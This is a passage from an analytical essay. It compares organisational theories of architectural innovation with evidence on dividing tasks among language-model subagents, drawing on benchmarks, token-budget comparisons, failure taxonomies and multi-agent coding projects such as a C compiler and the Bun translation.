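Clayton Christensen also studied disk drives, but he attributed established firms' failures to their focus on existing customers. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he argued that these firms had the money and skill to develop new designs, but used them to make what those customers wanted. Smaller drives at first held less data and appealed mainly to makers of new kinds of computer, so established firms neglected them until newcomers had taken the lead.

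The smaller drives were largely architectural innovations, because they combined mostly proven components in a new arrangement. Both accounts therefore predict that established firms would struggle with them, but for different reasons. If new dependencies are the cause, a firm's engineers should produce an inferior drive even when customers ask for it. If customers are the cause, the engineers should be able to build a good drive, and established firms should do well whenever their own customers want the change.

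The evidence from disk drives favours Christensen. Seagate's engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive by 1985, but the company shelved it after its main customers, who made desktop computers, showed little interest. Conner Peripherals, a newcomer, then built its business on 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. When those customers later wanted 2.5-inch drives, Conner soon took most of that market, although another firm had introduced the smaller drives first. Conner had kept its lead through a similar change of architecture.

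The evidence from aligners favours Henderson and Clark's explanation. Kasper's customers bought the proximity feature and complained when it didn't work well, so Kasper had good reason to improve it. Some chip makers may have avoided proximity printing because they needed the finest patterns. That could help explain why they rarely used Kasper's feature, but not why Canon's version became popular.

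Some cases contain both problems. In the 1950s, RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue a technology that seemed inferior. Sony entered the American market with small transistor radios that used some technology licensed from RCA. RCA's initial decision not to pursue the technology looks like the kind Christensen describes. But RCA still had great difficulty matching Sony's radios after they had clearly succeeded, when lack of demand could no longer be the reason.

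The two problems need different remedies. Seagate could have given the small drive to a separate unit and let that unit find its own customers. Kasper already had customers for its proximity aligner. A separate unit would have helped Kasper only if its engineers had also stopped assuming that the gap mechanism was good enough, for example by measuring the gap during exposure on the machines customers complained about.

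## When dividing work among language-model agents helps or hurts

GCA kept its engineers grouped by component even after the links between the components had changed. A language-model agent, a program in which a model uses tools step by step to complete a task, has no fixed departments. It can divide each task differently and hand the parts to *subagents*, other agents that each work on one part. In experiments, dividing work this way has produced large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. Most of the figures come from 2025 models, which newer models have since surpassed.

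### What a subagent sees

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a common arrangement. A lead agent plans the research and gives each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and task limits. Each subagent has its own *context window*, the text a model can take into account at once. The subagents search independently and return summaries of their findings. In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another.

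Suppose a lead agent asks one subagent to choose a laptop's processor and another to choose its fan. Each may choose well by its own instructions without knowing what the other chose. Only the lead agent can notice a mismatch, and only if the reports mention heat. The subagents are much like Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams, which each assumed the others would change nothing. The lead agent resembles Rivkin and Siggelkow's chief executive, except that the chief executive knew the exact payoff of every combination.

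A division can also fail when the parts don't depend on each other. When an early version of Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The subagents needed clearer boundaries between their tasks, not more information about one another's choices.

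### Where the comparison with organizations fails

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares the growth of agent systems with the growth of firms, which can become more or less efficient as they expand. But a firm has to hire and train ten more engineers, while a lead agent can start ten copies of a model almost immediately. Copies may also satisfy some dependencies by accident. For example, two copies that each have to assume a unit of measurement may well pick the same one. Copies may also make the same mistake, so agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten engineers.

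A program can also give a subagent the full record of another's work in seconds, whereas an engineer can't read everything a colleague wrote last month before each decision. Sharing full records still uses more computation. If ten subagents each read a record of 100,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), they process a million tokens in total. The record also has to fit in the context window. It contains only past choices, so two subagents working at the same time still can't see what the other will choose next.

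Finally, a lead agent can divide work differently for each task more easily than a firm can reorganize its staff, but it still has to find the dependencies. Subagents that exist for a single task also can't develop the contacts that gradually bring a firm's communication into line with the structure of its product.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work without communicating, and a program joins their outputs. In a *centralized* team, a lead agent directs the others. In a *decentralized* team, all the agents talk to one another. A *hybrid* team has a lead agent and some direct contact between the others.

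They tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for the last two benchmarks in this table, which shows average success rates across the models:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
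| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from relative changes. The last two benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.)

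On the financial tasks, one agent could examine news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at a firm's operations. On PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs added only messages.

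Decentralized teams, whose agents talked freely, did slightly better than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and Workbench (66.4%), but reached only 33.2% on PlanCraft. Across all six benchmarks, decentralized teams averaged 47.7% and single agents 46.6%. The type of task therefore mattered much more than the choice between structures that allow communication.

The difference between parallel and sequential work is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't measure it well. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a score from 0 to 1 for sequential interdependence and difficulty. Finance Agent, which had the largest gain, scores 0.41, and PlanCraft, which had the largest loss, scores 0.42, so the score can't account for the different results. Kim and colleagues attribute them to how easily the tasks can be divided, which they infer from examples of the agents' work.

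They also conclude that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and call this their most robust result. However, the term in their equation that holds up under stricter tests is the single agent's success rate, which shows that teams also do better on easier tasks. The term that would show extra agents helping less is only suggestive under those tests. The 45% threshold is a reasonable guess about when to try a team, but six benchmarks are too few to separate it from the effect of task structure.

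### Two coding agents with conflicting features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests dividing work between agents when the parts are likely to depend on each other. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two features to the same software. The features can work together, but the changes they require often overlap. For example, one feature might make images editable while the other adds backups to the code that saves them. Two agents each receive one feature, work on separate copies of the code, and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features. For comparison, they also give both features to a single agent.

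With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent using the same model. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and reduced conflicts between edits, but did not significantly improve the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write features that didn't work together. This problem needs different remedies from conflicting edits.

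In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, as the benchmark's usual design suggests, some decline would be likely even without coordination problems. For example, if each feature independently works 83% of the time, two will both work 69% of the time, but four will all work only 47% of the time. The observed decline is steeper, so poor coordination probably accounts for part of it.

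CooperBench shows that giving interdependent changes to separate agents can hurt performance even when the agents can talk to each other. It doesn't show how often a sensible lead agent would divide work this way. Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to conflict, and their pairs had no lead agent to define an interface in advance. Newer models may coordinate better, but a stronger single agent would also need a partner less.

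### A developer's own evaluation

Anthropic's research system handles tasks that are easier to divide. The company reports that Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split the list among subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. Finding one company's board members doesn't depend on finding another's, so the subagents didn't need each other's results.

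The 90.2% is a relative gain in a test that Anthropic designed and ran itself, so it can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' success rates. Anthropic also wrote that multi-agent systems were a poor fit at the time for tasks with many dependencies between agents or where all agents need the same context, and that most coding offered fewer opportunities for parallel work than research did. That fits CooperBench's results, although Anthropic was describing slightly older models.

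Anthropic found that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a typical agent, and may have done better mainly because it did more work.

### Whether the single agent had an equal budget

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a team with the best single agent available at the same total cost, including the cost of communication. Each message counts twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If four agents work in a chain, using 1,000 tokens each and passing on messages of 500 tokens, the total is

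4 × 1,000 + 3 × 2 × 500 = 7,000 tokens

A fair comparison would give the single agent 7,000 tokens as well.

As published, Anthropic's comparison doesn't meet this standard, because it reports no equal token limit. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Dividing the work may still be useful for that purpose, because several context windows can hold more than one can. But a better test would let a single agent use the same number of tokens, for example by saving notes and starting again with a fresh context.

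Kim and colleagues say that they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but their other figures make a full match hard to accept. Centralized teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents. They also had a reported 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens, compared with 67.7 for single agents. These can't be literal counts, because 67.7 would mean one success every 15 tokens. But since both kinds of system succeeded about equally often overall, the ratio between the two figures implies that the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens.

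*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) raises a similar concern, noting that Kim and colleagues reported an average without describing a limit enforced during each trial. It sets such a limit, but its pilot shows why choosing what to count is difficult. The single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would penalize teams mostly for reading the same instructions several times.

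Unequal budgets weaken the evidence for gains more than the evidence for losses. The teams' extra tokens could explain some of the improvement on Finance Agent, but they make the decline on PlanCraft more surprising. However, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps than the single agent, which could hurt performance on a long sequential task. CooperBench allowed each agent up to 100 actions, and pairs still did worse than a single agent despite having twice as many actions in total.

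*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that single agents consistently match or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts, when both are allowed the same total amount of thinking. It argues that passing messages between agents can lose information about the original question but can't add any. This argument applies most clearly to sequential reasoning. It doesn't rule out gains on research tasks, where a subagent that searches new sources adds information.

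Raw token counts can also make teams look more efficient than they are. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used more tokens than multi-agent runs, but only because they included more of the most demanding tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that tokens per agent first fall as a team grows, but the total keeps rising, so the lower average doesn't save money.

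### Division or repeated attempts

A team may also do better simply because it makes several attempts. On Finance Agent, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time. If three independent attempts each had that chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, because

1 − 0.651³ ≈ 0.72

That is higher than the centralized team's 63.1%. It is an upper limit, because some tasks fail on every attempt and the system would have to recognize the correct answer. Still, repetition alone could in principle produce a gain as large as the one Kim and colleagues observed.

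Their independent agents provide a partial test. Without a lead agent or any communication, they achieved about 70% of the centralized team's gain on Finance Agent, so much of that gain evidently didn't require coordination. On four of the other five benchmarks, however, independent agents did clearly worse than a single agent. Joining several outputs makes poor use of repeated attempts because it doesn't select the best one. A stronger control would run one agent several times on the whole task and choose among its answers, using the same total budget as the team.

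### Matching the partition to a dependency graph

None of these comparisons measured a task's interaction matrix and then changed only the partition. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, come closest. A language model reads a description of the software and predicts which files it will need and which files will depend on others. Their system, Co-Coder, weights each dependency by how much the two files share, then looks for a partition that keeps this cost low:

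cost = time for the longest chain of work + α × (total weight of the cut dependencies)

The number α sets how much communication matters relative to time. Suppose files B and C both depend on A, each file takes ten minutes to write, and each dependency split between two agents counts as two extra minutes. One agent writing all three files takes 30 minutes. If one agent writes A and B and another writes C, the longest chain takes 20 minutes, and the one split dependency brings the total to 22. Using three agents raises the total to 24, because it splits a second dependency without saving time.

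Yang and colleagues tested this on 28 Python projects in two benchmarks, with three runs each. All four arrangements used GPT-5 mini, including Claude Code's agent teams, so the results for those teams don't describe a Claude model:

| Arrangement | DevEval: tests passed | DevEval: cost per project | CodeProjectEval: tests passed | CodeProjectEval: cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | $0.25 | 20.1% | $1.03 |
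| One agent per file | 57.7% | $0.36 | 23.3% | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent teams | 54.1% | $0.23 | 16.3% | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | $0.18 | 34.1% | $0.67 |

Co-Coder passed more tests than the single agent at a lower cost and in about half the time, so a larger budget can't explain its advantage. A division that roughly follows the dependencies can therefore do better than either no division or the finest division, at least with this model.

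It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the partition, because other features of Co-Coder may also contribute. Its agents wait until the files they depend on are ready, while in the one-agent-per-file arrangement all the agents work at once. Co-Coder also runs the project's tests and sends failures back for repair, for up to ten rounds. The descriptions of the other arrangements don't mention such a loop.

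Two of the projects suggest that these differences matter, because better grouping can hardly explain Co-Coder's results on them. In TextCNN, each of Co-Coder's groups contained only one file, which is essentially the same as giving every file to a separate agent. Yet Co-Coder passed an average of 5.0 out of 10 tests, compared with 2.7 for the one-agent-per-file setup. In hone, the predicted graph had only one dependency, but Co-Coder passed 6.0 out of 7 tests, compared with 2.3 for the single agent.

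Yang and colleagues also report that Co-Coder's advantage over the single agent was larger in projects with denser dependencies, with a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects. But they measured the advantage by the number of additional tests passed, and some projects have over ten times as many tests as others. If it is measured by the share of tests passed instead, their figures give a correlation of about −0.1. Leaving out one small project with a single dependency raises the correlation to about 0.4. The data are consistent with a modest benefit from following the dependencies, but they don't establish one.

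Other work offers ways to build a cleaner test. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) uses a task's constraints to group its variables, keeping all the variables in each constraint together in at least one group. The groups can overlap, as long as their solutions agree on the shared variables. *MAC-Bench* (2026) builds tasks with recorded dependencies and partitions. It tells the model analysing a task not to infer a dependency just because two parts use the same input.

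With tasks like these, researchers could compare a partition that follows the dependencies with one that randomly assigns the parts to groups of the same sizes, while keeping the model, number of agents, schedule, repair rounds and token limit the same. If following the dependencies matters, the random partition should do worse, and the gap should widen as the dependencies become denser.

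## How missed dependencies surface when subagents' work is combined

A team's success rate doesn't show why it failed. With subagents, the cause may stay hidden until someone combines the parts, because each agent works in its own context and tests only its own part.

Suppose a lead agent has to build a small billing program. One part stores invoices, another displays them on a page, and two more parts do the same for refunds. Each page depends on how the matching storage code arranges its records. The refund storage code depends on the invoice storage code, because it subtracts refunds from invoices to find what a customer owes. The refund page should also look like the invoice page.

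| | Invoice storage | Invoice page | Refund storage | Refund page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invoice storage** | x | | | |
| **Invoice page** | x | x | | |
| **Refund storage** | x | | x | |
| **Refund page** | | x | x | x |

The lead agent has two subagents. It can divide the job by feature, with one agent for invoices and one for refunds, or by layer, with one agent for storage and one for pages. Each division cuts two of the four dependencies, but not the same two:

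| Division | Dependencies cut | Likely mistake | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| By feature | Between the two storage parts, and between the two pages | Invoices in cents, refunds in dollars | When someone checks a balance |
| By layer | Between each storage part and its page | The page asks for a "total" that the storage code calls an "amount" | When someone opens the page |

Under the division by feature, the invoice agent might store $50 as 5,000 cents while the refund agent works in dollars. The refund agent's test, with an invoice of 50 and a refund of 20, gives 30 and passes. In the combined program, the balance is 5,000 − 20 = 4,980 cents, or $49.80 instead of $30, and nothing crashes. Under the division by layer, one agent would choose the unit for both kinds of record. The pages agent might still misread cents as dollars, but a $50 invoice shown as $5,000 is easier to notice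 than a wrong balance. The lead agent might choose better by asking which mistakes would be easy to see, since counting the dependencies each division cuts would not help here.

### Choices nobody wrote down

The billing agents disagreed about something their instructions never mentioned. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, thinks this is the main weakness of dividing work among agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Yan imagines two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, so the finished parts don't belong in the same game.

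Copying the user's request to both subagents doesn't fully solve this, because the lead agent may have learned important details later in the conversation or while using its tools. Even if both subagents have the full record, they may give the bird and the background different styles when they work at the same time. Yan concludes that every action carries implicit decisions, and that developers should default to a single agent with one continuous context. If the context gets too long, another model can compress the history into its key decisions.

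The game is a hypothetical example, but Yan also reports a real case from 2024, when many coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model carry it out. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. The CooperBench pairs agreed on who would edit which lines and still wrote incompatible features, which is stronger evidence that talking doesn't always reveal conflicting choices. Yan argues from his experience of building agents, so the resemblance between subagents and Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams is an inference.

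jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) restated the argument that September, comparing divided work to a game of telephone. By April 2026 the position had softened. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that extra agents now help if they review, search or advise while only one agent writes. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe.

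The reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, which qualifies the earlier advice to share everything. Yan explains that it then has to reason from the code itself and can question instructions that the coding agent simply followed. It also has less to read. In the billing program, however, a reviewer would find nothing wrong with dollars in the refund code unless it also read the invoice code. Cognition sells the product and doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer misses.

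### Duplicated and overwritten work

Agents can also collide because two of them treat the same problem or file as their own. The signs are merge conflicts, several fixes for one bug, and changes that disappear.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a C compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git made the second choose again. This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

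In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes a collision in another project that came from agents sharing one copy of the code, not from the product's structure. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and had agents translate it from the language Zig to Rust. About two minutes in, one agent put unfinished changes aside, another brought a set back, and a third discarded everything. Sumner then banned the commands they had used and divided the agents among four copies.

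This could not have been predicted from an interaction matrix of Bun's files, because the agents depended on each other through their shared workspace. The simulated firms in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model have no equivalent dependency, since a team can make another team's choices worse but can't erase them.

### Parts that work alone but not together

An agent usually tests its part against a sample or a stand-in for the rest of the program. If the stand-in is built on the same mistaken assumption as the part, as the refund agent's sample invoice was, the test passes even though the whole program fails.

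Checks can also be too superficial to catch a missed dependency. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess program produced by ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles of people in a software company. The program compiled but didn't enforce the rules of chess properly. This is mainly a failure of checking, since the example doesn't show that two agents had made conflicting choices.

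The compiler project is a clearer case of parts that fail only in combination. To keep the agents from all working on the same bug, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler to compile the rest, chosen at random. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by the new compiler weren't the problem. If it failed, the test switched some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then work on different files.

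GCC in effect gave each file its own test, much as each faulty dial in Simon's safe clicks at the correct setting, though Carlini does not make this comparison. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs. A set of 1,000 files has 499,500 possible pairs, too many to try one by one, so Carlini used delta debugging, which tests smaller and smaller subsets until it isolates a combination that fails. Because the pairs were kernel files processed by the new compiler, not pieces of work by two agents, the failures show how testing parts separately can miss an interaction, but not that dividing the work caused it.

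### Repairs that break something else

Sometimes an agent fixes its own part by changing behaviour that another part relies on. The usual sign is that old tests start failing again while the total number of failures stops falling.

Near the end of the compiler project, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini added continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on each change, and stricter rules against changes that broke working code. This helped the agents test their work, but new features and fixes kept breaking existing features, so he still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations.

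That looks like the cycling in simulated firms, where one team's gain restarts another team's search. However, Carlini doesn't report that the code ever returned to an earlier state, and a single agent working on 100,000 lines could also break old functions. A developer could distinguish the two by recording whether the same tests alternate between passing and failing, and whether different agents made the changes that caused this.

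The software company Cursor had a related problem when it used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor at first required the code to be completely correct before every commit (a saved set of changes). One small error then stopped the whole system, as agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. When Cursor allowed some errors, the number stayed small and steady. In a later run, agents got a badly broken version of the browser working again in a few days, which suggests they weren't stuck in a cycle of creating errors as fast as they fixed them.

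### How many failures concern coordination

Cemri and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count such failures. They began by reading 150 traces, or records of what the agents said and did, and developed their categories as they read, an approach called grounded theory. Several people then labelled some of the traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven systems, and a language model labelled most of the traces.

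The resulting taxonomy, called MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step, disobeying the task, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

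The middle row is a poor estimate of how often missed dependencies cause trouble. Its largest item, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which can happen to an agent working alone. Failing to ask, withholding information, ignoring input and restarting a conversation together make up only about 12%. But a poor final check may also fail to catch a missed dependency, and that failure would fall in MAST's bottom row.

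The sample also leaves out much of what happened in the large coding projects. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the traces for one type of clash over shared data and found none, which puts the likely rate below 1%. Its program couldn't read the other half of the public collection. The percentages may therefore include very little overwritten work, which was a problem in all three coding projects.

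*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinator. Some of its categories, including repeated steps, don't arise in the same way when each agent has a private context. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub were of types with no MAST counterpart. Many of these were operational failures, so the result doesn't change how important coordination is. But it does mean that 32.3% is a share of the failures in one collection, not a general rate.

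### Where the boundaries came from

The three coding projects differed in how much of the partition already existed:

| Project | Agents and model | What supplied the partition | What the agents could test against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February 2026 | 16, Claude Opus 4.6 | Failing tests, then whole programs, then kernel files | Compiler test suites and GCC | Builds Linux, but can't yet replace an ordinary compiler |
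| Cursor's browser, January 2026 | Hundreds, mainly GPT-5.2 | Planner agents | Web standards and the project's own checks | Mostly runs, but Cursor built it only for research |
| Bun, May 2026 | 64, a pre-release Claude Fable 5 | 1,448 existing files | The old version's test suite | Passed its tests on all six platforms |

Bun's agents had the most help. The old files supplied the parts and most of the interfaces, because each function already had a name, inputs and a known behaviour. The tests also came from the old version and didn't depend on the language it was written in. By July, Willison (2026) had found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released Claude Code program, which suggests that many people were already using the new Bun.

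The old code's structure couldn't guide the split into packages. Bun had been a single unit in Zig, but Sumner wanted about 100 separate Rust packages, called crates, so that the code would compile faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and Bun's code had many circular dependencies. Agents had to work out where the code involved belonged and move it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Not all of these were missed dependencies between files, since Sumner had told the agents not to run the compiler while translating.

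The agents that wrote the compiler had no old files to translate, but compilers have a well-known structure. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by the compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who found the compiler more like "a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental one. The agents had probably learned much of how to divide the compiler into parts from existing compilers during training, although nobody has tested this.

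The agents building the browser had to invent more of the structure themselves. Their first simple version settled on an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial instructions. Fortune (2026) also reported that such systems weren't ready for production. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the same company moving its own product from one programming framework to another. The existing code supplied most of the structure, and the result passed early checks but still needed careful review.

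The pattern suggests that agents do better when someone has already divided the work, but how much of the difference comes from that division is unclear. Translating a program is also easier than designing one, and the projects used different models. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions, whereas Cursor says it left its system alone after starting it. All three accounts come from people at companies that sell AI tools.

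### How well the remedies work

The best support for settling interfaces first comes from Bun's translation from Zig to Rust. Before it began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to converting Zig patterns to Rust. Agents then made a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Without it, two agents could easily have made different assumptions about which part of the program should free the memory. Sumner tried the rules on three files before having agents translate the rest.

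Some mistakes still got through. In one, an agent wrote code that compiled but freed memory while a library was still using it. A reviewing agent that saw only the change found the error. Sumner didn't do a comparison run of the translation without the rules. He could write the rules because the old program showed what they had to cover. Cursor's unsuitable browser architecture shows the risk of deciding the structure when nobody has that knowledge.

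Lin reports that Cursor's agents first coordinated through a single shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did the work of two or three. Carlini's agents avoided queuing by using a separate file for each task. But both systems recorded who was doing each task, not what they had decided, so the invoice agent wouldn't have learned about dollars from a note like "refunds in progress".

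Cursor later had each worker write a report for its planner covering finished work, concerns and unexpected findings, which gives discoveries a way to reach the other agents. Yan still lists sharing discoveries as an open problem, because an agent has to recognize that its discovery matters to another agent. For example, the invoice agent might never think that using cents was worth reporting.

Putting one agent in charge of integration works only if it doesn't have to handle every change. Cursor tried an integrator and removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, an integrator that handled them one at a time would have had 3.6 seconds for each. The company kept planners that own a goal, divide it and read the workers' reports, while the workers merge their own changes. Yan prefers a similar arrangement, a manager with subagents,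 to a network of agents that negotiate with one another.

How agents coordinate can greatly change how often their edits conflict. Hyrax (2026) reports on a later Cursor experiment with the model Grok 4.5, in which the old system produced over 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours and the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. However, Git reports a conflict when two agents edit the same lines, so the billing program's mix of cents and dollars would not have counted as one.

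The evidence for testing the whole early is somewhat better, because Cemri and colleagues compared the same system with and without such a check. When they made ChatDev check its program against the task's overall goal, its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points. The check also used more computation, which may explain some of the gain. Bun's tests found problems that file-by-file review couldn't, and the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

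Cursor's trouble with perfect commits came from making every agent stop until all tests passed, so it isn't a reason to avoid testing the combined work early. Lin suggests letting agents continue with a few known errors while one agent regularly copies the code and repairs the copy for release. In the billing program, one early test that created a $50 invoice, refunded $20 and checked for a $30 balance would have caught the mistake before either agent had built much on it.

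The evidence for using code dependencies to compute how work should be divided is weaker. Co-Coder did well, but its repair loop and scheduling may explain much of its advantage. Early in the browser project, Cursor had an agent draw up a dependency graph and gave the parts to separate agents. The agents worked faster, but the results were hardly better. Lin attributes this to their inability to communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole. A graph drawn before the code exists can only contain dependencies that someone has predicted. In the billing program, it would probably show that refunds need invoice amounts, but not that the two agents had to agree on using cents.
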